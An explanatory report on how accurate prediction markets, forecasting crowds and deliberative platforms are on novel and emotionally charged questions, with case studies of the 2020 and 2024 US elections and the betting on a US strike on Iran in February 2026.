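# How prediction markets and deliberative platforms perform on novel, emotionally charged questions

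## How the mechanisms work and how their record is judged

People use prediction markets and forecasting crowds to estimate what will happen. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event occurs, and observers read the price as a probability. Members of a forecasting crowd, such as users of the website Metaculus, state their probabilities directly, and the organisers combine and score them. Organisers use citizens' assemblies, deliberative polls and online deliberation platforms to find out what ordinary people would want, or could agree on, after hearing evidence and listening to one another.

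Advocates propose prediction markets and deliberative platforms as aids to government, often for questions that are new or that frighten or anger people, where opinion polls and expert committees work poorly. The record of both methods on such questions is hard to establish, partly because the usual measures of forecasting skill are least reliable when there are few precedents.

### From a price to a probability

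A standard contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A trader who thinks the event is 80% likely would buy the contract at 70 cents, expecting to gain 10 cents on average. Someone who thinks it is 60% likely would sell at that price. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until the money on the two sides balances. Journalists and traders then read a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance.

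That reading is a convention. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) cites an older result by the economist Charles Manski, which shows that when traders disagree, the price need not equal their average belief. Suppose every trader stakes the same sum, and half believe the event is 90% likely while the other half believe it is 40% likely. Their average belief is 65%, but the price is 50 cents because equal money backs each side. A price therefore reflects how much money backs each opinion, and it comes close to the crowd's average belief only under favourable conditions.

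Kalshi, one of the two largest exchanges, operates under the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and matches buyers with sellers through an ordinary order book. Polymarket, the other, runs on a blockchain and lets traders use pseudonyms. On Manifold, a smaller site, people trade with play money. People have long disputed whether prediction markets need real money to work. Servan-Schreiber (2026), an entrepreneur who has made a living from such markets for 25 years, reports in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* that an experiment he ran more than two decades ago disproved the claim that they do.

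### Combining a crowd without trading

Scored crowd forecasting took its present form in 2011, when IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, opened a forecasting tournament to teams from five universities. *Compromising improves forecasting* reports that about 1,600 participants entered the first two years. Each had to give probabilities on at least 25 of several hundred geopolitical questions and update them as news came in. The winning team, later known as the Good Judgment Project, trained its forecasters and tracked their skill. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, one of its leaders, named the small group with the best records "superforecasters". He told a 2026 conference that they have no inside knowledge, and that they think in probabilities, revise them when evidence arrives and commit to numbers (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026).

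Averaging forecasts reduces error when people disagree, because the squared error of the average forecast equals the average of the individual squared errors minus the variance of the forecasts. Suppose two people forecast an event that does not happen, one at 20% and the other at 60%. Their squared errors are 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.20. Their average forecast, 40%, has a squared error of 0.16, and the difference of 0.04 is the variance of the two forecasts. Errors in opposite directions cancel, but errors that everyone shares do not, which is why *Wisdom of the silicon crowd* describes the effect as relying on independent and unbiased judgments.

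Organisers usually do more than take a plain average of the forecasts. They correct biases they can detect and give more weight to newer forecasts and to people with better records, as *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* describes. Some also push the average away from 50%, reasoning that each member is cautious because they hold only part of the evidence, while the group together holds enough to justify more confidence. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2016) call this kind of system a prediction poll and compare it with prediction markets as a rival way to collect and combine the same judgments.

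### Assemblies, deliberative polls and online platforms

Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose its members by lottery. They typically send invitations to thousands of randomly chosen households, then draw again from those who accept, so that the final group (often about a hundred people) matches the population in age, sex, region and education. Over several weekends, the members hear and question specialists and campaigners, talk in small groups with a facilitator, and vote on recommendations. These go to a government or parliament, which is usually not obliged to follow them.

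The political scientist James Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in the late 1980s as a survey with a discussion in the middle. A random sample of people answers a questionnaire. They then read briefing material that people on rival sides have checked for balance, talk in small moderated groups, and question a panel of competing experts before answering the same questionnaire again. The organizers don't ask participants to agree on anything, and they report the figures for opinion before and after. In better designs, a control group answers both questionnaires without taking part in the rest. If opinion changes among participants but not in the control group, outside news is unlikely to be the cause.

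Online deliberation platforms collect less detailed input from far more people. On Polis, a widely used platform, participants can write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements, but cannot reply to them. The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Software groups people with similar voting patterns, and some platforms use bridging, which ranks statements by the support they get from people who usually disagree. Participants are mostly self-selected, so the results may not represent the wider public.

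### Questions of fact and questions of value

The political scientist Christopher Wlezien told Undark (2026) that it was "kind of funny" to compare a "forecasting device" with a "preference-registering device". He was speaking of markets and opinion polls, but the contrast also applies to deliberation. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* lists whether the United States will have at least 10,000 measles cases in 2026 among the useful questions for markets. That question will have a single answer on a known date. Whether schools should turn away unvaccinated children can't be settled this way, because people who agree on every forecast about measles can still weigh a parent's freedom and a classmate's safety differently.

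Researchers can score a forecast against the outcome, but they need other tests for a deliberative body. One is representativeness, or whether members resemble the public in their attitudes to the topic as well as in age and region. Researchers also test members' knowledge before and after deliberation, and look for changes of opinion that follow from arguments and evidence and exceed any change in a control group. Legitimacy depends on whether outsiders who dislike the recommendation would still accept the procedure as fair. The last test is effect on policy. It is easy to see whether a government adopts a proposal, but hard to tell whether the body influenced that decision, since the government may have wanted the policy anyway. A body can do well on all these tests and still recommend something that turns out badly.

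Real decisions mix questions of fact and value. A government considering closing schools needs to estimate how many infections a closure would prevent and decide how much lost schooling that is worth. Markets can help answer the factual question. Decision markets, which compare prices conditional on acting and on not acting, are meant to turn such forecasts into advice, but somebody still has to choose the outcome that counts as success.

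### Calibration, Brier score and recall

Scoring a forecast requires a numerical probability and a rule for settling the question. Tetlock complains that experts prefer phrases like "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80% and so can never turn out wrong. Resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether a question counts as Yes or No, prevent similar vagueness about whether the event happened.

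A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was sound. Before polling stations opened in Israel in October 2026, Polymarket traders gave Gadi Eisenkot a 56% chance of becoming prime minister and Benjamin Netanyahu 27.5%. The first exit polls then put Netanyahu ahead. Israelinfo's *Миллионы долларов за ночь* (2026) called this a failed forecast in a market with more than $70 million in its main contract. It may have been, but events with a true chance of 27.5% happen more than a quarter of the time, and only a series of forecasts can show whether the probabilities were sound.

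Calibration is tested over a series of forecasts by checking, for example, whether about 30% of the events given a 30% chance occurred. The Brier score is the average squared gap between each forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance expects a score of 0.21 by saying so, but 0.30 by saying 0% to look decisive. Recall is the share of events that happened to which the forecaster had given a probability of 50% or more beforehand.

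Two forecasters each assess the same 100 possible events, of which 10 will happen. Forecaster A knows only the base rate, the past frequency of such events, and gives each event a 10% chance. A is perfectly calibrated. A's Brier score, the average of the squared errors, is 0.09, from ten errors of 0.9 and ninety of 0.1. Ninety percent of A's forecasts fall on the right side of one half. A's recall is zero, because A rated none of the ten events that happened as likely. Forecaster B has learned something about the individual cases. B gives ten of the events a 70% chance, and seven of them happen. B gives each of the other ninety a one in thirty chance, and three of them happen.

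| | A: 10% for everything | B: 70% for ten, 3.3% for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Perfect | Perfect |
| Brier score | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Forecasts on the right side of one half | 90% | 94% |
| Recall | 0% | 70% |

A and B are equally calibrated and have nearly the same share of correct calls. However, B would have warned an official about seven of the ten events, while A would have warned about none.

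Statisticians make the difference visible by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, here 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so it is the same for everyone who forecasts these questions. Resolution (distinct from the resolution of a question) measures how far a forecaster separates events that happen from events that do not. A's resolution is zero and B's is 0.04, and this difference accounts for the whole gap between their scores. Tetlock says good forecasting depends on both calibration and resolution.

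### One million forecasts

In 2026 Justin Dickerson, Hila Shinitzky and colleagues on a team led by the psychologist Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University published an unusually large test of calibration in *PNAS*. They gathered 1,014,122 forecasts on resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, covering ten years, twelve domains and horizons from a few hours to several years.

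Overall the forecasts were highly calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of p% happened about p% of the time, on each platform and in many of the domains. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), calibration was already good after the first quarter of a contract's life, when most of the relevant information did not yet exist. Accuracy then kept improving, mainly because resolution improved as participants got better at telling the events that would happen from those that would not.

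The remaining errors were systematic and lay in areas where a government would most want help. Participants overestimated the probability of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the probability of events involving elections. So when a war contract traded at 30 cents, the event has tended to happen less than 30% of the time. The preprint, *The knowability of the future*, ended by suggesting that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed". The published abstract, quoted in Tabarrok's *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026), is more cautious. It refers to "informative estimates of event likelihood" and warns that platforms give no certainty about individual events.

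The economist Tabarrok welcomed the main result with the words "Can't beat that". Five days later, Decker (2026) objected in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*. In most team sports one side wins and the other loses, so a market that gave every team a 50% chance in every game would be perfectly calibrated but uninformative. A market that gave one team a 100% chance in every game and was wrong in 1% of games would be less well calibrated but much more useful. Their Brier scores would be 0.25 and 0.01. The objection is correct as a point about measurement, and forecaster A above is another example of it.

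But Decker also found, comparing Brier scores, that market prices consistently beat the alternative forecasts he tried, except for sports betting odds, which are market prices themselves. In geopolitics, they beat ViEWS, an Uppsala University system that forecasts combat deaths. He also tested whether more money makes prices more accurate. Traders who win a bet tend to put the winnings into the kinds of market they already trade in, so a lucky result in one market causes a nearly random inflow of money to another. In the short run, the extra money changed neither prices nor accuracy. He leaves open the possibility that people do better research when they expect a large market.

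Le's study suggests why pooled calibration can look so good while particular prices mislead. It covers 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, and fits an adjustment that, apart from a constant, raises the odds implied by a price to a power b. When b is 1, prices need no correction, and when it is above 1, they are too close to 50%. For Kalshi's political contracts about a week before they settle, b is 1.83, so a price of 70 cents, or odds of 7 to 3, corresponds to a true chance of about 83%. Prices of weather contracts in their last two days are instead too extreme. Across all times to settlement, a price of 75 cents has corresponded to a chance of about 89% in politics and 69% in weather. Le estimates that roughly half of the raw variation between such groups of contracts is noise, but the political pattern appears on both exchanges.

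Le found that prices sit too close to the middle, which makes favourites too cheap and long shots too expensive. Dickerson and colleagues report a different error for elections, a bias in one direction. Both errors can occur at once. Wlezien, too, had documented overpriced long shots in US elections in 2008.

### What novelty and emotion change

Prediction markets appear to perform best on questions like the next day's temperature. For each city, Kalshi lists contracts for different temperature ranges, such as "82–83°F", and their prices together form a probability distribution. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) compares five years of this trading in seven American cities with the National Blend of Models, the most accurate single public forecast. The market forecast was more accurate in six of the cities. Over all cities and days,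 its typical error was about 10% smaller by the end of the first hour of trading. Le found the prices of these same contracts too extreme, so a market with flawed calibration still provided better information than the official source.

Much of that success probably depends on repetition. The question returns every day with the same wording, a thermometer reading settles it, and a trader who misjudges Monday can improve by Wednesday. A novel question, meaning one with no close set of past cases to provide a usable base rate, has none of these advantages. Forecasters have to choose an analogy before they can decide which past cases to count, and they may choose different ones. The people who write the resolution criteria must guess what form the event will take. An unprecedented event may well fall between Yes and No, and the price then partly reflects bets on how a referee will read the rules.

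Novel questions also have fewer informed participants. According to Direct Message News' *Yale study of 1.72 million Polymarket accounts* (2026), Theis Ingerslev Jensen and co-authors found that about 3% of Polymarket's traders produce its accuracy, while the majority fund it with their losses. If that is right, a crowd's size is a poor guide to how much it knows, and when the skilled few have no edge on a question, nobody corrects the rest. Small groups can also move prices for reasons other than skill. *פולימרקט בבחירות בישראל* (פרל, 2026), which covers a study of the 2026 Israeli election contracts, reports that a handful of users held most of the money and that two accounts raised one price from 0.7 to 6.65 cents, close to a tenfold rise in the apparent probability.

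When a deliberative body takes up a novel question, nobody has tested arguments from which to write a balanced briefing, and experts may disagree about basic facts, so the organisers' framing has more influence. However, participants may not yet have taken sides.

Emotion can distort forecasts in several ways. People who want an outcome tend to overrate its chances, and partisans may buy a contract out of loyalty. These biases need not distort the price if opposing loyalties balance or calmer traders take the other side. Fear or hope that most participants share is a bigger problem, because averaging does not remove it. ויסברג (2026), in *החוקר שבדק מיליון הימורים ומוכן להמר בעצמו על תוצאות הבחירות*, interviewed Gilead days before the Israeli vote about how emotion skews forecasts on security and why people should not rely on Polymarket ahead of an election. Emotion is a plausible reason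 for the inflated war probabilities, but there are other possible explanations. Participants also overestimated the chances of technology events, which few people dread as they dread war, and most dramatic events are long shots, which markets often overprice anyway.

In a discussion, the effect of emotion depends on who talks to whom. People who already lean one way tend to lean further after talking among themselves, so organisers seat people with different views together and train moderators. Sometimes people object to the question itself. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tried to set up a market for geopolitical forecasting. Members of Congress were appalled at the idea of betting on national security, and some said it could aid terrorists. Servan-Schreiber recalls that the project ended quickly, so nobody learned how accurate it would have been.

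Crossing novelty with emotional charge gives four kinds of question.

| | Calm | Charged |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Tomorrow's high temperature in an American city | A US presidential election; abortion law in Ireland |
| **Novel** | Progress on AI benchmarks, as forecasters saw it in 2022 | The US strike on Iran in February 2026; the first months of COVID-19; whether to slow AI development |

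The line between novel and familiar questions is blurry, and novel questions can become familiar. COVID-19 was novel in January 2020, but two years later forecasters had long series of case counts to work from. An election is a familiar type of event even when one of the candidates is unfamiliar.

### Why a good average does not settle the matter

Most of the evidence on markets comes from familiar questions. In Le's data, sports accounted for two thirds of all trades up to the end of 2025 on Kalshi, one of the four platforms in the *PNAS* study, and politics accounted for 3% of contracts. Le's classification has no separate category for war.

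A pooled average can therefore hide large errors on a small group of questions. For example, a market might price 50,000 questions at 50%. Of these, 49,000 are routine, and half of them resolve Yes. The other 1,000 are unprecedented, and only 10% of them resolve Yes. Overall, 49.2% of the questions resolve Yes, so the market looks almost perfectly calibrated even though its prices on the unprecedented questions were 40 percentage points too high. Errors in opposite directions, such as the overestimates for war and the underestimates for elections, can also offset each other in a pooled figure.

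The obvious remedy is to score unprecedented questions separately, but that leaves too few to judge the prices reliably. Suppose traders price ten such events at 10% each and none of them happens. That would occur about 35% of the time if the prices were exactly right and about 74% if the true chance were 3%, so the result hardly distinguishes good prices from prices three times too high. Telling the two apart with any confidence takes roughly a hundred comparable questions. Recall, the more informative measure for war markets, is also limited by small samples because it counts only the events that happened.

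## Betting on US presidential elections in 2020 and 2024

US presidential elections stir strong feelings, but they also have a long record of polling and betting. Pollsters began using representative samples in 1935, and bettors traded openly on presidential races outside the New York Stock Exchange and in the city's hotels from 1884 to 1940. According to Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, the betting favorite won every one of those races but one. A lack of precedents is therefore unlikely to explain the errors of modern election markets.

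### 2020: Trump at 9 cents after losing

News organisations called the 2020 election for Joe Biden on 7 November. Long afterwards, traders on PredictIt, a small exchange set up for research, were still paying 9 cents for a contract on Donald Trump becoming the next president. Scott Alexander recalls this in his Astral Codex Ten post *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced*. Some commenters defended the price by saying that recounts might still overturn the result, but some of the scenarios people were betting on required Trump to win California, where his campaign had not asked for a recount.

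Partisan belief can explain why somebody would buy at 9 cents, but not why other traders didn't push the price down to almost nothing by betting against Trump, which meant paying 91 cents for a nearly certain dollar. PredictIt's rules took away most of that gain. The exchange limited each trader to $850 per contract and kept 10% of profits and 5% of withdrawals. Someone who deposited $850, bet all of it against Trump at 91 cents and then withdrew the proceeds would have gained about $29, after waiting for the exchange to settle the contract. The same trade would have broken even at about 94.5 cents.

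Fees alone could therefore keep a beaten candidate's price at 5 or 6 cents for people bringing in new money. The betting limit, the wait and the risk of a wrong ruling by the exchange plausibly account for the rest of the price. Alexander also cites taxes, better uses for the money, and regulations that keep many skilled investors out of these markets.

The misreading mattered because a real 9% chance that the loser would take office would have been a constitutional emergency. But the problem seems to have mostly affected questions that were already settled. Crane and Strumpf cite an earlier analysis of 2020 by Crane and a co-author, which found that a trader relying on FiveThirtyEight's poll-based model could have beaten PredictIt's prices only on near-certain contracts. PredictIt forecast better than the model when the result was in doubt.

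### 2024: a favourite at 60% and one very large bettor

Much more money was at stake in 2024. Polymarket's users traded about $3.6 billion on the presidential winner. Kalshi, which could not list election contracts until October, handled more than $250 million. Over the final month, Trump's chances averaged 57% to 60% on the exchanges without PredictIt's low betting limit, and 53% on PredictIt. Three leading poll-based models put his chances at 50% or 51%.

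Critics blamed the difference on the traders, who were mostly young men and, on Polymarket, users of cryptocurrency. They also pointed to a French banker known as "Theo", who spent tens of millions of dollars on Trump contracts from mid-October. At one point Theo held more than 20% of the shares that would pay out if Trump won, according to DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, while the largest holder of Harris shares had 7%. Polymarket had usually put Trump's chances about 4 points higher than the forecasters on Metaculus did, but the gap reached 13 points at the height of Theo's buying.

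The economist Rajiv Sethi suspected manipulation, then withdrew the suggestion once the trader's identity and motive were known. After Trump won, Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets for the Win* (2024) pointed out that the trader, a French banker called Theo, had been pushing the price towards the right answer and stood to make almost $50 million. Alexander was not persuaded, because the price still depended on how much money Theo had, which had no bearing on Trump's chances. He reckons that the price would have been about 54% without Theo, and that a richer Theo could have taken it to 90%.

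### How much the result proves

Crane and Strumpf scored the forecasts daily, using trading records that Kalshi supplied. The table shows average Brier scores for the last month of the campaign, except for the House contracts, whose scores cover only the final six days because they did not trade earlier.

| | National race | 7 battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
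| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin (model) | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| The Economist (model) | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |
| FiveThirtyEight (model) | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |

Every market beat every model in the national race. Crane and Strumpf also calculated that someone who used one of the models to bet against Kalshi's prices on that race would have lost between 92% and 100% of their stake.

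These scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because all thirty days depend on a single outcome. A forecaster who gave Trump a 50% chance every day would have scored 0.25, about the same as the models, and one who gave him 60% would have scored 0.16. Had Harris won, the 60% forecaster would have scored 0.36 and the ranking would have been reversed. The seven battleground states add less evidence than seven independent contests would, because Trump won all of them and a polling error in one state tends to recur in the others. The Senate races are a fairer test because the parties split them, and in those races the markets and FiveThirtyEight scored nearly the same.

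The model clearly outperformed the markets in the House districts. Traders had put only $236,000 into those 24 contracts, and Crane and Strumpf suspect that such small sums gave traders little reason to correct the prices. They concede that the sample is too small to rule out chance.

Alexander had made the general point about single outcomes just after the election. Suppose someone starts out 90% confident that Metaculus was right to say 50%, and gives a 10% chance to Polymarket's 60% being right. Trump then wins. Both forecasts had treated that as quite likely, so the win hardly separates them:

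(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.88

Someone who was 90% confident in Metaculus should now be 88% confident, and someone who began with no preference should favour Polymarket by only 55 to 45. Even if 60% were the correct probability in every election, it would take about 150 elections, or nearly 600 years, to get from an even split to 95% confidence.

The argument doesn't establish which starting point is reasonable. Alexander based his 90% partly on the 2022 midterms, when, in one comparison, every forecaster with no money at stake beat every real-money market. He also cites a longer comparison in which FiveThirtyEight and the markets were about equal. That record justifies doubting that the markets are superior, but 90% seems high given only one good year for their rivals.

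### Two thousand five hundred contracts

One way to avoid relying on a single result is to examine many contracts. In *Prediction Markets?*, Clinton and Huang (2025) examined more than 2,500 political markets on four exchanges during the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. Prices did better than chance, which roughly means they were on the right side of 50 cents, 93% of the time on PredictIt, 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket, the exchange with the most money.

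The three percentages are not quite comparable. According to a revised abstract of *Prediction Markets?*, PredictIt's 93% is based on prices on the eve of the election, when forecasting is easiest, while the other two are averages over all active political markets. The exchanges also offered different types of contract. Kalshi and especially Polymarket listed contracts on a candidate's exact winning margin, or on whether a candidate would say a particular word in a speech, and these were the least accurate. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), once Clinton and Huang allowed for the type of contract, the difference between Kalshi and Polymarket was no longer significant, but PredictIt was still more accurate than both. Markets with heavier trading were not more accurate.

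Kalshi rejected the study. Its head of media relations, Jack Such, told DL News that the right test is calibration, and that by that test Kalshi is "almost perfectly accurate". He was right about the weakness of the study's measure. If every contract trades at 60 cents and 60% of them pay out, the prices are perfectly calibrated, but the measure counts 40% of the contracts as misses. Whether 67% is a poor score depends on how hard the questions were.

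But calibration is a poor defence of political markets in particular. In Le's data, the average gap between Kalshi's prices and the actual frequency of events was about 12 percentage points in politics, compared with roughly 2 points or less in sport, finance, weather, entertainment and cryptocurrency. Kalshi's pooled record is good because most of its trading is not about politics.

Clinton answered that accuracy was not really the paper's point. Its main finding was that the same contract had different prices on different exchanges, and that daily price changes on one exchange were largely unrelated to those on another. The prices of contracts on a Trump win and a Harris win should add up to a dollar, but on 62 of the last 65 days they did not. In 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets, a rise one day tended to be followed by a fall the next. Contracts on a Democratic win by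 6 to 7 points and on a Republican win by the same margin sometimes moved in the same direction, even though they could not both pay out. Clinton concludes that traders were often reacting to one another rather than to political news.

These findings are compatible with Crane and Strumpf's, because the two studies measured different things. Crane and Strumpf compared markets with models, mostly on the main races, and scored how close each forecast came to the outcome. Clinton and Huang counted word-in-a-speech contracts together with presidential contracts and scored each as a hit or a miss. PredictIt ranked first in Clinton and Huang's study but last among the markets in Crane and Strumpf's, which shows how much the choice of measure matters. Its average of 53% for Trump was above 50%, as was Polymarket's 60%, but it was further from the outcome.

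Prices can be noisy and still accurate. Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 2.4 points higher than Kalshi's, and both moved from day to day for no obvious reason, yet both finished closer to the outcome than a model that stayed near 50%. The noise matters more to people who read a small daily move as the public's judgment of a debate or speech. Television viewers are likely to do that, and in December 2025 Kalshi signed agreements to supply its prices to CNN and CNBC.

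### Why political prices sit too close to 50%

The 12-point gap follows a consistent pattern, with political prices too close to 50% at nearly every point before the event. Le found this pattern in most of the ten kinds of political contract examined on Kalshi, including those on governors' races and the New York mayoral election.

Politics nevertheless has the best Brier score of the six domains, 0.119, against 0.185 for sport. Political prices distinguish very well between events that happen and events that don't. They tend to be too close to 50%, but a reader who knows this can adjust for it.

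Nobody has established the cause of the compression. Kalshi's fees average a little over a cent per contract in both politics and other domains, so they cannot explain why politics is different. Le suggests that traders with strong and opposite convictions keep buying on both sides, which holds the price near the middle. If so, political feeling does affect the price, but it makes the forecast less confident rather than shifting it towards one party. The compression was worse among large trades on Kalshi, but that pattern was not reliable on Polymarket.

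Le's adjustment would turn a 60-cent price a week before an election into a chance of about 68%. Alexander thought the same 60-cent price should have been nearer 50 cents. The adjustment can't settle this disagreement, because Le estimated it partly from the 2024 contracts.

### How a market of partisans can get the price right

Kalshi's election traders were 86% male and half of them were under 30. An opinion poll with that sample would be worthless without heavy correction. A market weights people differently, by the money they commit. In the simplified model that Crane and Strumpf use, the price is the average belief of the traders, weighted by dollars:

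price = sum of (each trader's dollars × that trader's probability) ÷ total dollars

In a hypothetical market, 900 loyal supporters each stake $20 and believe their candidate has an 80% chance of winning, while 100 traders with no loyalty each stake $2,000 and believe the chance is 60%. The average estimate is 78%, but the price is about 62 cents. If the exchange limited everyone to $20, the price would be 78 cents. Bias therefore distorts the price only if the traders who stake most of the money are biased.

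On Kalshi in 2024, people who made exactly one election trade put 73% of their money on Harris and lost 56 cents for every dollar they traded. They were 13% of users but accounted for only 0.1% of the volume. People with more than 5,000 trades were 0.2% of users, accounted for 79% of the volume and made a small profit.

Crane and Strumpf estimated traders' politics from the 2024 vote in their home zip codes. Casual traders in Republican areas bet a larger share of their money on Republicans than those in Democratic areas did, by about 7 percentage points. Among people with more than 100 trades, the difference was zero. Kalshi's money came mostly from strongly Democratic areas, but 60% of it was bet on Republican candidates.

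Political loyalty does not explain all of the casual traders' losses. One-time traders from Republican areas also tended to bet on Harris, which suggests that many of them liked a cheap contract with a large potential payout.

PredictIt, which capped each trader's stake at $850 per contract, fits this explanation. In its 2016 presidential market, registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump and registered Democrats put 36%, a far wider gap than on Kalshi. The day before that election, the price implied a 22% chance of a Trump win. However, only 239 of the traders were registered with a major party, and a single election result is weak evidence for or against a market's accuracy.

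Although the Kalshi data show that traders' politics did not distort the price, they do not show where the price came from. Kalshi's traders could see Polymarket's prices and may largely have copied them. The heavy traders who bet mainly on one side did show some partisan difference. They also did very well, but with only one election to judge from, that could have been luck.

### The informed 3%

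Roberto Gomez-Cram of London Business School, Theis Ingerslev Jensen of Yale and their colleagues found that about 3% of Polymarket's traders produce its accuracy. They analysed the exchange's complete trading history from 2023 to 2025, covering 1.72 million accounts and almost $14 billion of trading. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes their method. For each account, the researchers kept the events, prices, amounts and times of its trades, but chose at random whether it had bought or sold. They repeated this 10,000 times. An account counted as skilled if it had traded on ten or more events and its real profit was larger than in at least 95% of the random versions.

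About 3.14% of accounts passed, which is weak evidence of skill on its own because a test of this kind lets through about one unskilled trader in twenty. The better evidence is that 44% of the accounts identified as skilled on some events passed again on others, compared with roughly 10% in similar studies of mutual fund managers. These accounts' trades also predicted the next price movement and the final outcome. Gomez-Cram concludes in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that this minority makes prices more accurate throughout a market's life and reacts to news as soon as it arrives. The majority do most of the trading but don't make prices more accurate.

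That last detail seems to conflict with the dollar-weighted model, in which whoever has the most money sets the price. Both can be true if the uninformed majority's bets largely cancel out, so that a smaller amount of informed money sets the price. Skilled accounts and professional market makers together received a little over 30% of the gains, and the rest went to accounts that the test classed as lucky.

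The finding is only indirect evidence about elections, because the overall figure pools politics with sport and cryptocurrency. Nechepurenko argues that it should be broken down by subject, since someone who bets well on basketball may know nothing about how Pennsylvania will vote. The test also cannot distinguish analysis from secret information. Someone who opens an account to trade on one secret and never trades again would not be counted as skilled.

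## Betting on war: the US strike on Iran in February 2026

Unlike people who bet on the 2024 election, who knew the date of the vote, people who bet on war have to judge both whether an attack will come and when. A government that plans an attack hides the date and may not have chosen it yet. When Polymarket began listing contracts on a US strike on Iran in December 2025, traders had one close precedent, the American bombing of Iranian nuclear sites that June. IBTimes UK's *Suspected Insiders Reportedly Made Nearly £780K Betting on a US Strike* puts total trading on contracts with different deadlines at $529 million. About $90 million of that was on the contract for 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel attacked.

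### Reading a set of deadlines

Polymarket listed the question "US strikes Iran by...?" with 63 deadlines between 11 January and 31 December 2026. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) calls such a set a deadline ladder. On 21 February, a week before the attack, the contract for 28 February traded at 20 cents, the one for 31 March at 63 cents and the one for 31 December at 75 cents. Traders therefore considered a strike likely by the end of March, which the 28 February price alone would not have shown.

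A strike by 28 February is also a strike by 31 December, so the later contract pays out whenever the earlier one does. The difference between two contracts' prices is therefore the chance that the strike comes between their deadlines. Dividing a contract's price by the 31 December price gives the chance that the strike comes by that contract's deadline, given that it comes by 31 December. For 28 February, this is 0.20 ÷ 0.75, or about 0.27.

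| Deadline | Price | Chance of a first strike in this period | Chance of a strike by this date, if there is one in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 0.20 | 20% | 27% |
| 31 March | 0.63 | 43% | 84% |
| 31 December | 0.75 | 12% | 100% |
| No strike in 2026 | – | 25% | – |

Traders thought a strike was likely and that March was the likeliest time for it.

That day, 25 contracts on a strike by a given date were still open. Seven, all trading below 50 cents, expired before the attack. The other 18 resolved Yes, but only eight of them, with deadlines at the end of March or later, traded above 50 cents. Recall, the share of Yes outcomes that traders had rated at least 50% likely, was 8 out of 18, although all 18 paid out because of the same attack.

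Traders misjudged the date in both directions. On 14 January the contract for a strike by the end of that month reached 78 cents, and no strike came. On 30 January the contract for 28 February traded near 60 cents, but by the day before the attack it had fallen to 7 cents.

Fan and colleagues separate the two kinds of error with the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that forecasters gave to what happened. Scores closer to zero are better. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the score splits exactly into a part for whether and a part for when. With only the three contracts above, the calculation is:

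log₂ 0.20 = log₂ 0.75 + log₂ 0.27

−2.3 = −0.4 − 1.9

Most of the penalty came from doubt about the date. Even so, the price held some information about timing. If traders had spread the same 75% evenly over the rest of the year, they would have given a strike by 28 February only about a 3% chance.

The same method splits a trader's profit. Someone who bought the 28 February contract for 20 cents made 80 cents when the strike came. About 7 cents of that came from predicting a strike, and 73 cents from predicting its date.

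### How much warning prices gave of 208 events

To find out whether the Iran contracts were typical, Fan and colleagues collected all 1.24 billion trades made on Polymarket between November 2022 and September 2026. From 3,686 markets on geopolitical conflicts, they picked out unscheduled events that did happen, such as strikes, ceasefires and talks. An AI agent searched the web twice for the first report of each event, and a third search settled disagreements. They kept the 208 events they could date to within six hours. For each event, they took the most heavily traded contract that it resolved to Yes and checked whether the price had been at least 50 cents beforehand. For comparison, they used 51 interest-rate decisions by five central banks.

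| Time before the first report or announcement | Geopolitical events at 50 cents or more | Central-bank decisions at 50 cents or more |
|---|---|---|
| Seven days | 43% | 98% |
| One day | 56% | 100% |
| Six hours | 64% | – |
| One minute | 78% | – |

Military strikes were among the hardest events to foresee. One day before the event, the median price was 97 cents for talks, meetings and calls but 32 cents for both strikes and ceasefires. Contracts with more trading gave no earlier warning.

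These percentages probably overstate how well the markets warn of events. They leave out events on which nobody had listed a contract, and in 76 of the 208 cases the main contract opened less than a week before the event. Asterisk (2026) argues that a story must already be big before it attracts enough traders to produce a useful price. It finds evidence that conflict markets help people monitor known risks, but no evidence that they help detect new ones.

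However, the gap between wars and interest rates mostly reflects how predictable the events are. Central banks publish the dates of their meetings, while the planners of the June 2025 strike sent out decoy bombers. Even a perfect forecaster with only public information would give a well-hidden attack a low probability. The 56% shows that a low price is a poor reason to feel safe, but it does not show that an intelligence agency or a team of superforecasters would have done better than traders, because Fan and colleagues did not score any other forecasters on the 208 events.

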